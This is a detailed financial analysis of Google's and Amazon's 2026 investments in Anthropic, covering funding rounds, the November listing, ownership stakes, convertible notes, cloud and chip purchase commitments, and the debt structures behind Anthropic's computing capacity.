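Microsoft is the only other obvious source of the missing $10 billion. It had committed $5 billion to Anthropic in late 2025 (Fortune, 2026), so it could have supplied at most half. Google would then have had to invest the other $5 billion in the round and a further $5 billion elsewhere in the same few weeks.

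Google could instead have lent the money through the facility in return for notes, but Anthropic had made no request under the facility by 30 June. Amazon's accounts changed in the same way as Alphabet's. After Amazon put its $5 billion into the round, its second-quarter report showed $15.0 billion left on its own facility, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

Investors in a funding round normally pay the same price, so Google probably invested at the May valuation of $900 billion before the new money. Google's contract could have set a different price, and Anthropic blacked out several prices in the contracts it published. At the May price, $10 billion would have bought about two-fifths as many shares as the first $10 billion bought at the February price.

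### The purchase at the listing

Google made its third payment when Anthropic listed its shares. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, set out an offering of 825 million Class A shares at $70 to $78 each.

Anthropic ended up selling more shares at a higher price. Trading began on 19 November, and the sale closed the next day. According to Anthropic (2026), investors bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, for $93.5 billion. This included 147 million extra shares that the banks that organized the sale had an option to buy. Anthropic received $91.6 billion before fees, and existing shareholders who sold some of their stock received the rest.

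Google bought its shares in the private placement, a separate sale in which seven companies paid $26.0 billion for 313 million shares of Class N stock, at the same $83 per share. *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026) reported that Google and the chip company Nvidia committed $10 billion each. AMD, another chip company, paid $2.5 billion, and Broadcom paid about $1 billion. That leaves about $2.5 billion for Microsoft, the memory maker Micron and TSMC Partners, an affiliate of the chip manufacturer TSMC.

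#### Why the facility shrank

Under the March agreement, Google's purchase reduced the facility dollar for dollar, from $20 billion to $10 billion. Google's maximum total payment remained $40 billion.

AMD had similarly promised to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips, and its $2.5 billion purchase counted toward that promise. Zinner therefore treats $12.5 billion of the private placement as money Anthropic had already arranged, subject to conditions. Only the other $13.5 billion added to the financing Anthropic had already disclosed.

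The change gave Anthropic cash in place of a conditional promise. It also meant Anthropic could no longer request $10 billion in a year when selling shares might be difficult. Anthropic had little reason to regret this in November, with about $117 billion coming in from the listing after expenses.

#### The ownership threshold and the rollover note

The companies signed the purchase agreement before they knew the offering price or how many shares Anthropic would sell. A low price would have given Google more shares for its $10 billion, and a small offering would have diluted its stake less. Either could have pushed Google toward its ownership limit, presumably the 14.99% ceiling.

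To deal with this, the agreement fixed the amount of money and let the number of shares vary, with the rollover note covering any difference. For example, if Google had been able to buy only 100 million shares at $83, it would have paid $8.3 billion for them and $1.7 billion for a note, so Anthropic would still have received $10 billion.

The 313,253,007 shares in the private placement cost almost exactly $26 billion at $83 each, the full amount the seven buyers had agreed to pay, so Google did not need the note. Based on the share counts in the November filings, the price would have had to fall to about $24 for Google's purchase to take it over the 14.99% threshold, if Anthropic had sold the number of Class A shares it planned on 17 November.

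### Is it 13.7% or 13.4%?

Reports from just before the listing gave Google 13.7% of Anthropic instead of 13.4%. The higher figure was a projection that assumed an offering price of $74, the middle of the range. At that price, Google would have received 135,135,135 shares for $10 billion under its purchase agreement, as EconoTimes reported from the filing. At $83, it received about 120.5 million.

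Anthropic also sold 155 million more new Class A shares than it had planned, not counting the underwriters' extra shares. The higher price and the larger offering together lowered Google's percentage by about a quarter of a percentage point. Rounding can account for the rest of the difference.

Even 13.4% is slightly too high, because it leaves out the underwriters' 147 million extra shares. Counting them lowers Google's stake to between 13.2% and 13.3%.

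Amazon could dilute Google further. It still holds convertible notes from its early investments, and Lichtenberg found that Amazon would own about 3.48 billion shares, or 23.6% of Anthropic, if it converted all of them. Google's stake would then fall to about 12%. Amazon can't currently convert all the notes unless it waives the limit on its own holding. Anthropic will presumably keep issuing shares to its employees, which would also dilute Google.

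### What the stake is worth

If Google spent $33 billion in total, it paid an average of about $18.60 for each Anthropic share. At $83 a share, its stake was worth almost four and a half times what it paid, a gain of about $114 billion. Alphabet had already reported much of that gain as profit. The total cost may be closer to $34 billion, depending on whether the $750 million note from 2023 was part of Google's earlier $2 billion commitment, but this makes little difference to the gain.

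Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, which made Google's stake worth about $157 billion. Each $1 change in the share price changes that value by about $1.8 billion. Google could not easily sell the whole stake, because it owns more than 1.5 times as many shares as investors bought in the public offering, and selling them quickly would probably lower the price.

#### Two ways to value Anthropic

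If 13.4% of Anthropic was worth $147 billion, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion. But news reports at the time of the listing valued it at $1.5 trillion at the same share price. The lower figure includes only the shares that existed after the listing, while the higher one presumably also includes shares Anthropic may have to issue later, such as those for employees and for Amazon's remaining notes. Amazon's notes alone would add about $128 billion. If all of these shares are issued, Google's current holding will be a little under 10% of the total.

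This difference also affects older estimates of Google's stake. Fortune's June 2026 estimate of about $135 billion was too high, probably because it multiplied Google's 14% of the existing shares by the May valuation of $965 billion, which also counted future shares. At the end of June, Alphabet valued all its non-marketable securities, including its Anthropic stake, at $131.5 billion.

Multiplying the number of shares by the price per share gives a better estimate. Google held about 1.65 billion shares before its November purchase. If the valuations of $965 billion in May and $1.5 trillion in November both counted future shares, the May price was equivalent to about $58 a share, which would make Google's stake worth roughly $95 billion that month. The February 2026 figure of $46 billion to $49 billion is probably too high as well, because it also comes from multiplying a percentage by a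 valuation.

#### Which money earned the gain?

The same valuations give a rough idea of how much each of Google's payments was worth at the listing price:

| Google's investment | Cost | Approximate value at $83 a share |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2026 | $3 billion to $4 billion | $90 billion |
| Series G-2 | $10 billion | $33 billion |
| Series H (probable) | $10 billion | $14 billion |
| Private placement | $10 billion | $10 billion |

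Google's early investments therefore account for about three-fifths of the stake's value but only about a tenth of its cost. The April commitment has so far earned Google a gain of about $27 billion on $30 billion, mostly from the first payment, which Google made at the February price.

### Why $30 billion hardly changed the percentage

Google owned 14% of Anthropic in March 2025 and slightly less in November 2026, after investing $30 billion more. An investor's percentage rises only if it buys a larger part of the new shares than it already owns of the company. Anthropic raised so much money from others in 2026 that Google's $30 billion was only about enough to keep up:

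| Anthropic's fundraising in 2026 | Total raised | From Google | Google's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series G, February | $30 billion | None known | 0% |
| Series G-2 | About $15 billion | About $10 billion | 67% |
| Series H, May | $65 billion | Probably $10 billion | 15% |
| Listing and private placement, November | $117.6 billion | About $10 billion | 9% |
| Total | About $228 billion | About $30 billion | 13% |

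Google probably supplied 15% of the money in the May round and already owned about 15% of Anthropic, so its ownership percentage barely changed.

In November Google supplied a smaller part, and its percentage fell. It owned about 13.8% of Anthropic just before the company issued the new shares, counting Amazon's newly converted notes. If other investors had bought Google's portion of the new shares, its stake would have dropped to 12.5%. With the $10 billion purchase, it ended up at 13.4%. Google would have needed to spend about $14.5 billion to stay at 13.8%, but its option covered only $10 billion.

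As in earlier years, the rising share price made keeping up more expensive. Google's $10 billion in November 2026 bought only 0.9% of Anthropic.

Google's share of the money raised is only a rough guide to its stake, because each dollar invested early in the year bought more shares. Google benefited from this by making one of its three payments at the February price. Other new shares diluted its stake, including those issued to Amazon for its notes, to employees, and in the funding round that Anthropic (2025) announced in September 2025.

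If other investors had bought the shares Google bought in 2026, Google would now own about 8% of Anthropic. On this estimate, the $30 billion added roughly five percentage points to Google's stake, nearly all of which offset dilution.

### The last $10 billion

Anthropic can still request $10 billion from Google until December 2030, if it meets the revenue targets and the conditions in its computing contracts. The ownership ceiling is no longer much of an obstacle, though in April it made it difficult for Google to take shares for all the money it had promised. At $83 a share, another $10 billion would raise Google's stake to only about 14.0%. If Anthropic's share count stayed the same, the notes would have to convert at less than about $37 a share to take Google over 14.99%.

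The conversion price is not public, but Alphabet's accounts suggest it is not a bargain. Alphabet treats its commitment as a derivative, a contract whose value here depends mainly on Anthropic's shares and Anthropic's chances of meeting the milestones. At the end of June, when $20 billion was still outstanding, Alphabet recorded the commitment as a $457 million liability, meaning it expected the arrangement to cost slightly more than it would bring in.

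If instead the notes converted at the February price and Alphabet expected Anthropic to request the money, the commitment would have been worth many billions of dollars to Google, because Anthropic's valuation had more than doubled since February. Alphabet would then have recorded an asset. So either the notes convert at close to the market price, or Alphabet thought Anthropic was unlikely to request money on such poor terms. Alphabet's valuation relies on its own models and probability estimates, but it makes a large hidden profit in the remaining commitment unlikely.

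## How does Google's commitment compare with Amazon's?

Amazon announced a similar commitment to Anthropic four days before Google did. On 20 April 2026, it agreed to invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later, on top of the $8 billion it had invested since 2023. In return, Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business.

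Google promised more money, but Amazon has the larger claim on Anthropic. At the listing price, Amazon's shares and notes were worth about $289 billion, compared with $147 billion for Google's shares. Amazon had paid $18 billion for its shares and notes, a little over half of what Google had paid.

| | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate investment | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Later money, as announced | Up to $30 billion | Up to $20 billion |
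| What unlocks the later money | Anthropic's revenue, plus terms in certain computing contracts | Amazon's delivery of computing capacity |
| Expiry | December 2030 | 30 months after the listing, or about May 2029 |
| Instrument | Nonvoting preferred stock, then convertible notes | Nonvoting preferred stock, then a credit facility |
| Ownership ceiling | 14.99% | 12%, as a limit on converting notes |
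| Anthropic's purchase commitment | About $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | At least $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Last reported balance of the facility | $10 billion | $15 billion |

Anthropic must pay for the capacity it has committed to buy from both companies, whether or not it uses it. The commitments average about $16.5 billion a year for Google and $11 billion for Amazon, so Google's minimum is larger even though Anthropic calls Amazon its primary provider. Anthropic may spend more than the minimum with either company.

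### Revenue targets and delivery milestones

The conditions on the two investments sounded similar in the April announcements. Amazon referred to "certain commercial milestones", and Google's deal included performance targets. Anthropic mentioned no condition on Amazon's $20 billion.

The filings show that the two facilities depend on different companies' performance. Google's funding depends mainly on Anthropic's sales. Amazon's becomes available as Amazon itself meets milestones for delivering computing capacity, according to *The Judgment Calls* by Cape Fear Advisors.

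Having commitments from both companies protects Anthropic better than a single commitment of the same total size, because the two have different conditions. If Amazon delivers all its chips on time in 2028 but Claude's sales fall short of Google's target, Google can defer payment, while Amazon's money remains available. If Claude sells well but Amazon's new data centers open a year late, Anthropic may have to wait for Amazon's money but can still ask for Google's, provided it meets the terms in its computing contracts.

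Amazon's own deliveries of capacity determine when it has to lend to Anthropic. Anthropic's bills grow as that capacity arrives, so the money comes at about the time Anthropic needs it. But a long delay at Amazon could hold up both the chips and the financing, just when Anthropic would have to rent replacement capacity from someone else.

Rijo found that, in the published contracts, Anthropic redacted the amounts of capacity that release Amazon's money. If the $20 billion were spread evenly over the five gigawatts in the April deal, each gigawatt would release $4 billion. The actual schedule could release most of the money early or only at the end.

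Amazon put $5 billion into the May funding round and had an option to invest up to $5 billion more, half the size of Google's option. It did not take part in the November private placement. The listing reduced Google's option because Google bought shares, and it gave Amazon's option an end date.

Together the facilities still offer up to $25 billion, a little over a third of the $70 billion in computing commitments due in the year after the listing. They are therefore useful as a reserve but no longer central to Anthropic's finances.

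### How Amazon's notes work

Amazon invested its first $8 billion through convertible notes between the third quarter of 2023 and the end of 2025. It converted some of them into preferred stock in early 2026. The notes remaining before the listing represented $6.2 billion of lending and could convert into 1.84 billion shares at about $3.37 each.

At the listing price of $83, Amazon could in effect buy each share for 4% of its market value. The low price suggests that the companies fixed the terms well before Amazon paid, because Amazon was still paying for notes in late 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion. Google's $750 million note followed a similar timetable.

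#### Why only some of them converted

Amazon could not convert all its notes at the listing because of the 12% limit. In *What Each Buyer Received*, Cape Fear Advisors calculated from the final prospectus what happened to them:

| | Shares | Value at $83 a share |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's shares before it converted notes at the listing | 1.64 billion | $136 billion |
| Notes converted at the listing | 0.29 billion | $24 billion |
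| Amazon's holding after the listing | 1.94 billion | $161 billion |
| Notes not yet converted | 1.55 billion | $128 billion |
| Total if all notes convert | 3.48 billion | $289 billion |

Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6% of Anthropic, or about 14.5% counting the extra shares the underwriters bought. If all notes were converted, Amazon would own 23.6%.

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic, even though its notes can convert only until its stake reaches 12%. The limit is probably based on a larger share count. Amazon already owned about 14% of the existing shares before it converted any notes at the listing, so a 12% limit based on existing shares would have blocked the conversion. Amazon's holding is 12% of about 16.1 billion shares, which is between the 13.2 billion that existed after the listing and the 18.1 billion that Cape Fear Advisors counts if Anthropic issues every share it may owe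 to employees, Amazon and others.

The unconverted notes became "rollover notes". At the end of each quarter, Amazon can convert as many of them as the limit allows. It can convert more as Anthropic issues shares to others, but this is slow. For Amazon's full 3.48 billion shares to equal 12% of the company, Anthropic would need about 29 billion shares, more than twice as many as it had after the listing.

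Amazon can convert its notes faster by waiving the limit, which it chose not to do for the listing, or by selling some of its shares and converting notes to replace them. If it sold 500 million shares, it could convert notes into at least 500 million new ones and own about as much of Anthropic as before. The limit therefore restricts how much Amazon owns at one time, but it does not stop Amazon from eventually receiving all the shares its notes convert into.

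Amazon loses little by waiting, because the notes rise in value along with the shares. Going above 20% might also bring more attention from regulators and make it harder to present the stake as a passive investment.

Unlike Google's shares, the notes also protect Amazon if Anthropic does very badly. They convert at the lowest of $3.37, the offering price, and a ten-day average of the market price. Amazon lent about $5.2 billion through the remaining notes. If the average share price fell to $2, Amazon could convert them into 2.6 billion shares, still worth $5.2 billion, instead of 1.55 billion shares.

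Notes that haven't converted by their maturity date are repaid in cash. If Amazon would get back only what it lent, it would have a strong reason to waive the limit before then, because at $83 it would otherwise receive about $5 billion instead of $128 billion of shares.

### Why Amazon's claim is so much larger

Amazon's advantage over Google comes almost entirely from before 2026, when it invested at least twice as much and paid a somewhat lower price per share. Excluding the shares it probably got for its $10 billion in 2026, Amazon has a claim to an estimated 3.2 billion shares from its first $8 billion, at an average of $2.50 each. By the same estimate, Google's $3 billion to $4 billion from before 2026 bought about 1.1 billion shares at $2.80 to $3.70 each.

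Google then invested three times as much as Amazon in 2026, but by that time each dollar bought far fewer shares. Google paid $10 billion for 120 million shares at the listing. On the same day, Amazon got more than twice as many by converting notes it had received for lending about $1 billion.

Estimates of Amazon's stake varied widely before the listing because of the notes. At the end of June 2026, Amazon valued its preferred stock at $92.5 billion and its notes at $97.9 billion. INDmoney, an investment site, explained that the often-quoted figure of nearly 20% came from dividing the $190.4 billion total by Anthropic's valuation. This figure is a reasonable measure of Amazon's economic interest, but it includes shares Amazon doesn't yet own.

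Amazon and Anthropic disagreed by $15.7 billion about what the notes were worth, according to an earlier comparison of their filings by Cape Fear Advisors. Amazon valued them at $146.2 billion, or about $79 a share, and Anthropic at $130.5 billion, or about $71. The listing then gave both companies a market price to work from, and at $83 a share it was higher than either estimate.

Google's position is easier to understand than Amazon's because multiplying the number of shares it holds by the market price gives a good estimate of the position's value. The same calculation for Amazon leaves out more than two-fifths of the total.

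Anthropic also reports a loss whenever Amazon's notes rise in value, which does not happen with Google's shares. With 1.55 billion shares still owed to Amazon, each $1 increase in the share price adds about $1.5 billion to that loss. Amazon leaves its gains on unconverted notes out of its reported profit. Even so, its Anthropic stock accounted for most of the $62.9 billion it gained on private companies from January to September 2026, as Lichtenberg reported.

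### What Anthropic gains from having two backers

Amazon and Google compete to sell computing, and Anthropic can credibly threaten to take its next large order to either of them because it already runs Claude on both companies' chips. A company whose software ran only on Amazon's Trainium chips would need months of engineering work to move a large job to Google's TPUs, and Amazon would know this when it set a price.

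The order of events probably helped Anthropic too. It had already signed its investment agreement and TPU contract with Google when it announced the Amazon deal, so it could negotiate with Amazon knowing it had another source of money and chips. This may help explain why Amazon's facility has no known revenue target, though there is no direct evidence of that.

Google and Amazon both paid the February share price in their first purchases of 2026, so competition between them did not get Anthropic a better one. Anthropic needed a lot of computing capacity quickly and bought it from both, so it could not easily use one company's offer to bargain with the other. Its bargaining power should be greater when it has enough capacity and is choosing where to expand.

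Anthropic's long contracts limit this power. It has already promised Amazon $110 billion, so it can only threaten to give Amazon less of its future growth. But Anthropic has other large suppliers to turn to, since its minimum commitments to Amazon and Google together make up about a quarter of its $895 billion in computing commitments.

Amazon also has reasons beyond the value of its stake to keep Anthropic as a customer. Anthropic was using more than one million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips in April 2026. Anthropic's engineers speak with Amazon's almost daily and give Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design unit, feedback on future Trainium chips. Amazon can use the resulting improvements to attract other customers. This work also makes it harder for Anthropic to leave, because more of its software becomes specific to Amazon's chips.

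### What the deals leave both sides free to do

Neither deal stops Anthropic from using the other investor's chips. The announcement of the May funding round, reproduced by GIC, listed five gigawatts of computing capacity from Google and Broadcom alongside up to five from Amazon, even though it called AWS Anthropic's primary cloud provider and training partner. Anthropic had also arranged to use Nvidia-type GPUs in Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, two data centers owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX.

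Anthropic is also free to sell Claude through competing clouds, and does. A general ban on using competitors would be hard to reconcile with what Anthropic has done, but the published contracts have large gaps, so they could contain narrower restrictions, such as a promise to run certain jobs on a particular company's chips.

Amazon and Google are equally free to supply Anthropic's competitors. Amazon announced in its first-quarter results that OpenAI had committed to use about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity, starting in 2027. Google also needs TPUs for its own Gemini models. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud providers may prioritize their own needs or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". Their large stakes in Anthropic give Amazon and Google a reason to supply it if chips become scarce again, but Anthropic may still have to compete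 for capacity with their other customers and their own AI models.

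## What computing capacity does Anthropic buy from Google, and who pays for it?

By November 2026 Anthropic had arranged for about six gigawatts of TPU capacity through Google and Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips. Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, and it also leases TPUs that other companies borrow money to buy. Anthropic is supposed to pay for all of this eventually, but Google and Broadcom have promised to cover some of the losses if the payments stop.

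### How many gigawatts?

Reports and announcements described three batches of capacity:

| Date | Capacity | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Up to one million TPUs, drawing more than one gigawatt | During 2026 |
| 6 April 2026 | "Multiple gigawatts" of next-generation TPUs | From 2027 |
| 24 April 2026 | Five gigawatts, according to news coverage of Google's investment | Over five years |

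The three figures add up to at least eight gigawatts, but the two April figures probably describe the same capacity. On a June earnings call, Broadcom's management separated the more than one gigawatt it was supplying to Anthropic in 2026 from a further agreement signed in April, according to a transcript published by VectorShift. Notes on the call by techstock01, in *Broadcom*, put the April agreement at "another 5 gigawatts". The October 2025 capacity is therefore additional to the April capacity.

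In May Anthropic also listed five gigawatts from Google and Broadcom together. If Anthropic had signed two separate deals in April, the list should have shown at least seven gigawatts. Google may have promised five gigawatts on top of Broadcom's figure, but then it is hard to see why Anthropic would have left several gigawatts off a list meant to impress investors.

The $35 billion chip financing announced in June doesn't add capacity either. Apollo (2026), the investment firm that led it, said the money was for more than one gigawatt of capacity that Anthropic had already announced. TradeInformer's *Apollo leads $35 billion Broadcom AI financing tied to Anthropic expansion* links the financing to the October 2025 plan.

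The first of the six gigawatts was due to start running in mid-2026, and the other five will follow from 2027 onwards.

### The contract with Google

Anthropic signed its cloud contract with Google in March 2026, the same month as the investment agreement. The companies amended the contract through October, as Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The contract sets a minimum for Anthropic's spending from April 2026 to July 2033. If Anthropic spends less, it must pay Google the difference, which is called a "true-up". For example, if Anthropic used only $100 billion of Google's services by July 2033, it would owe Google another $21.3 billion, subject to adjustments and exceptions.

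Anthropic can end the contract only if Google seriously breaches it and fails to put things right, Zinner found.

The minimum was $114.5 billion when Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October. A week later it was $121.3 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The end date stayed the same, so the companies had probably agreed in October on more capacity or a higher price. The final prospectus kept the higher figure.

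Google can't count on receiving the money at an even pace. Sean points out that a minimum commitment becomes revenue only as the supplier builds and delivers the capacity.

Anthropic accepts such long contracts because comparable computing capacity costs significantly more under short-term commitments. It spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026. Partly as a result, it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

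Anthropic has also agreed to buy more TPU capacity from Google and other providers, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. It estimates the cost at $125 billion to $150 billion, depending on how much the providers deliver, at what price, and whether certain deployment conditions are met. Because these terms are unsettled, the company leaves the purchase out of its table of obligations. Some of this capacity may well be part of the five gigawatts announced in April, since deliveries from 2027 to 2031 would take five years.

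### Why did the press report $200 billion?

In May 2026 The Information reported that Anthropic had committed to spend $200 billion with Google over five years. Reuters' *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (2026) attributed the figure to one person with knowledge of the matter.

The $200 billion over five years averages $40 billion a year, while the minimum disclosed in the prospectus averages about $16.5 billion a year, a proportionally wider gap than the one between the totals.

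One possible explanation is that the $200 billion included Google's part of the extra TPU capacity. Google would have to supply about $79 billion of that capacity, or between 52% and 63% of Anthropic's estimate, to bring the total from $121.3 billion to $200 billion. That share is plausible for the company that designs the chips. The source may also have given the amount Anthropic expected to spend, which could be far above the minimum.

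Neither explanation fits perfectly. The Information calculated that Anthropic accounted for more than 40% of the revenue backlog Google had just disclosed, and a backlog normally includes only sales under signed contracts, not uncertain purchases or hopeful forecasts. But the 40% may be the source's $200 billion divided by Google's total, in which case it isn't separate evidence.

Zinner concludes that the prospectus doesn't necessarily correct the press report, because the two figures may cover different agreements. That seems right, but the $121.3 billion figure is more useful because Anthropic is legally bound to pay it, while $200 billion is at best an estimate of what it might end up paying.

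### What else has Anthropic promised to pay?

Google's contract is about 13% of Anthropic's total commitments, which reached $900.9 billion in the amended prospectus of 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The total had been $895.4 billion a week earlier.

The largest known parts come from Sean, Zinner and Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*:

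| Supplier | Amount | Ends | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (cloud) | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon (cloud) | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft (cloud) | At least $44.9 billion | Mid-2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft hasn't delivered |
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | $161.2 billion | Five years for one large lease | Unclear; some defaults bring payments forward |
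| SpaceXAI (Nvidia chips) | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, from early 2027, with 90 days' notice |

These add up to about $558 billion. If the total counts each of them in full, around $343 billion is left for everything else, including data center leases. One example is a 20-year lease of 401 megawatts in Kentucky from the developer TeraWulf, which Cape Fear Advisors found in TeraWulf's filings.

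#### The part Anthropic can cancel

The SpaceXAI agreements are the main known exception to Anthropic's fixed bills. Spending under them should reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. Neither side can cancel until the lock-in periods end in January and March 2027.

If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, the agreements would end by about June 2027. It would pay at most $28 billion from October 2026 until then, so it could avoid more than $80 billion of the $120.5 billion. That is roughly a tenth of its total commitments. But SpaceXAI has the same right to cancel, so Anthropic could lose this capacity while it still needs it.

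#### When the bills arrive

Only $70.7 billion of the total is due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. On that date Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, and it expected about $117 billion more from its listing. Together, these sums would cover that year's payments about three and a half times, without any revenue from customers.

The following years look much harder to fund. Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of the commitments to fall before the end of 2030. Subtracting the first year leaves an average of at least $117 billion a year from October 2027 to December 2030. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion, so these commitments alone would require much higher revenue or much more money from investors. The remaining $449 billion averages about $30 billion a year from 2031 to 2045.

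Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company bases its commitments on a growth scenario near the 10th percentile. That means it tries to buy only as much computing capacity as it could afford if growth were lower than in about 90% of the outcomes it forecasts. How safe this is depends on the forecast, and a company whose revenue has grown roughly tenfold in a year could be badly wrong about its 10th percentile.

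### How lenders pay for the first gigawatt

Google's cloud contract can't cover the cost of all six gigawatts of TPUs. The chips and networking equipment for the first gigawatt cost about $35 billion. At that price, six gigawatts would cost around $210 billion, excluding buildings and electricity.

For the first gigawatt, Anthropic and its suppliers instead used a special-purpose company, which exists only to own the chips and owe the debt on them. The arrangement works as follows:

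1. Apollo and another investment firm, Blackstone, led a group of investors that agreed to lend the special-purpose company about $35 billion. Other investors took roughly half of it. The company can draw the money over several years, according to Milbank (2026), the law firm that advised the investors.
2. The special-purpose company buys TPUs and networking equipment with the loans.
3. Fluidstack, a cloud company that rents and operates data centers, installs the equipment. Fierce Network's *Broadcom, Apollo, and Blackstone launch platform to deploy 20GW of AI infra* gave mid-2026 as the starting date.
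4. Anthropic leases the equipment and pays rent, which the special-purpose company uses to repay its lenders.
5. Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of the debt, so that lenders don't have to rely only on Anthropic and on the resale value of the chips.

The lenders don't all take the same risk. Shortly before the deal closed, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* gave the expected split as about $6 billion of A1 notes, $25 billion of A2 notes and $4.5 billion of B notes. The A notes are senior, so their holders get paid before the B noteholders. Broadcom's $29 billion covers most of the $31 billion of senior notes, and possibly all if the final amounts were slightly lower.

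Broadcom's guarantee is "residual value support", which means that Broadcom makes up the difference if the used chips turn out to be worth less than an agreed amount. The value of used AI chips is hard to predict because newer ones do more work with the same electricity.

Anthropic doesn't have to come up with $35 billion upfront. Augment also reported that the parties intended to keep the deal off the balance sheet, presumably Anthropic's, since the special-purpose company is the borrower. But Anthropic still owes the rent, and its $900.9 billion total includes its lease obligations.

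#### A second company for 2027

On 26 October 2026, the day Anthropic made its prospectus public, a group of lenders announced $63 billion for another special-purpose company. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes nearly the same structure, in which the company will buy Broadcom's AI chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027.

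The three banks are arranging the debt with the first claim on the company's assets, and Blackstone is providing committed funding for the debt with the second claim. Broadcom again offers residual value support, this time equal to the full amount of the first-claim debt.

At the first deal's price per gigawatt, $63 billion would equip about two of the five gigawatts due from 2027. Someone will have to finance the rest, either through more companies like these or in Google's own data centers.

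### How Google guarantees the buildings

The chips also need somewhere to run, and this is where Google gives a guarantee of its own. 智通财经's *谷歌母公司为Anthropic提供350亿美元融资支持 加码美国AI数据中心建设* (2026), a Chinese report based on people familiar with the matter, named five sites that supply Anthropic through Fluidstack:

| Developer | Site |
|---|---|
| TeraWulf | Lake Mariner, near Buffalo, New York |
| TeraWulf | Abernathy, Texas |
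| Cipher Digital | Colorado City, Texas |
| Hut 8 | St. Francisville, Louisiana |
| A joint venture of Next Frontier and Fluidstack | Sullivan County, Indiana |

The developers issued more than $15 billion of bonds in nine months to build these data centers. They expect to repay the bonds from Fluidstack's rent, and Fluidstack expects to pay that rent with money from Anthropic.

Bond investors had good reason to doubt this chain. Fluidstack is much smaller than the companies on either side of it, and a building designed for AI chips may be hard to rent to anyone else. For every bond issue, Google therefore agreed to make the lease payments if Fluidstack defaults or goes bankrupt. These guarantees presumably let the developers borrow at lower interest rates, and Anthropic gets capacity that might otherwise have been delayed or never built.

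The guarantee is separate from Google's promise to invest up to $40 billion. Google pays nothing under it unless something goes wrong, so it doesn't reduce the amount Anthropic can still request from Google.

### How Broadcom can lend Anthropic the rent

Under an agreement that took effect on 31 March 2026, Anthropic can also pay its chip rent by giving Broadcom up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash. Rijo found that the notes can cover only the quarterly fees that an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom under an equipment lease, so Anthropic can't use them to raise cash for other expenses.

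Broadcom is to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, about a third of the cost of a five-year, $125.2 billion lease of TPU capacity, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. Broadcom can bring in another company to provide the financing, and the loan notes can convert into Anthropic shares.

Broadcom adds the 9% interest to Anthropic's debt every quarter instead of collecting it, so the interest compounds. If Anthropic covered $10 billion of rent this way and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $15.6 billion, or about $19 billion at the 13% breach rate.

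These terms make the notes an expensive last resort for a company with as much cash as Anthropic had after its listing. Anthropic said it did not expect to issue any before the listing. The notes would be more useful in a year of weak sales and few new investors, because Anthropic could keep using the chips without paying for all of them immediately.

Broadcom also has some protection. Anthropic put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit in April 2026 and may have to add more. Certain defaults would also make a large part of the lease payments due immediately and limit Anthropic's ability to pay them with notes. So the notes could help Anthropic through a cash shortage, but probably only if it used them before missing a payment.

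### Who loses if somebody can't pay?

If Fluidstack failed while Anthropic was doing well, Google would have to pay the rent on the data centers. Google's loss might be small, because Anthropic would still want the capacity and another operator could take over the sites and collect its payments. Anthropic's main worry would be whether its chips kept running until that happened.

If Anthropic failed, the damage would be far greater. Fluidstack would lose the income it uses to pay the developers, so Google might have to honor its lease guarantees as well.

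| Who | What they could lose if Anthropic failed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's shareholders, including Google and Amazon | Most or all of their investment, because creditors come first |
| Google, as a supplier | Unpaid cloud bills and minimum payments, plus rent on the guaranteed data centers |
| Broadcom | Up to $29 billion on the first chip financing, more on the second, unpaid rent and any notes it holds |
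| Lenders with a junior claim on the chips | Possibly everything they lent |
| Lenders with a senior claim on the chips | Little, unless Broadcom couldn't pay either |
| Holders of the data center bonds | Little, unless Google couldn't pay either |

Suppose Anthropic stopped paying when the first special-purpose company still owed $25 billion to senior lenders and $4.5 billion to junior lenders, and the chips sold for $15 billion. The senior lenders would receive all $15 billion, and the junior lenders would get nothing. Broadcom would pay the senior lenders the remaining $10 billion if its guarantee covered their whole shortfall.

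The size of the losses would depend heavily on why Anthropic failed. If its customers had moved to a competitor, that competitor would need more computing power and might rent the same chips and buildings. Google could also use spare TPUs for Gemini. Google and Broadcom might then recover much of what they paid out.

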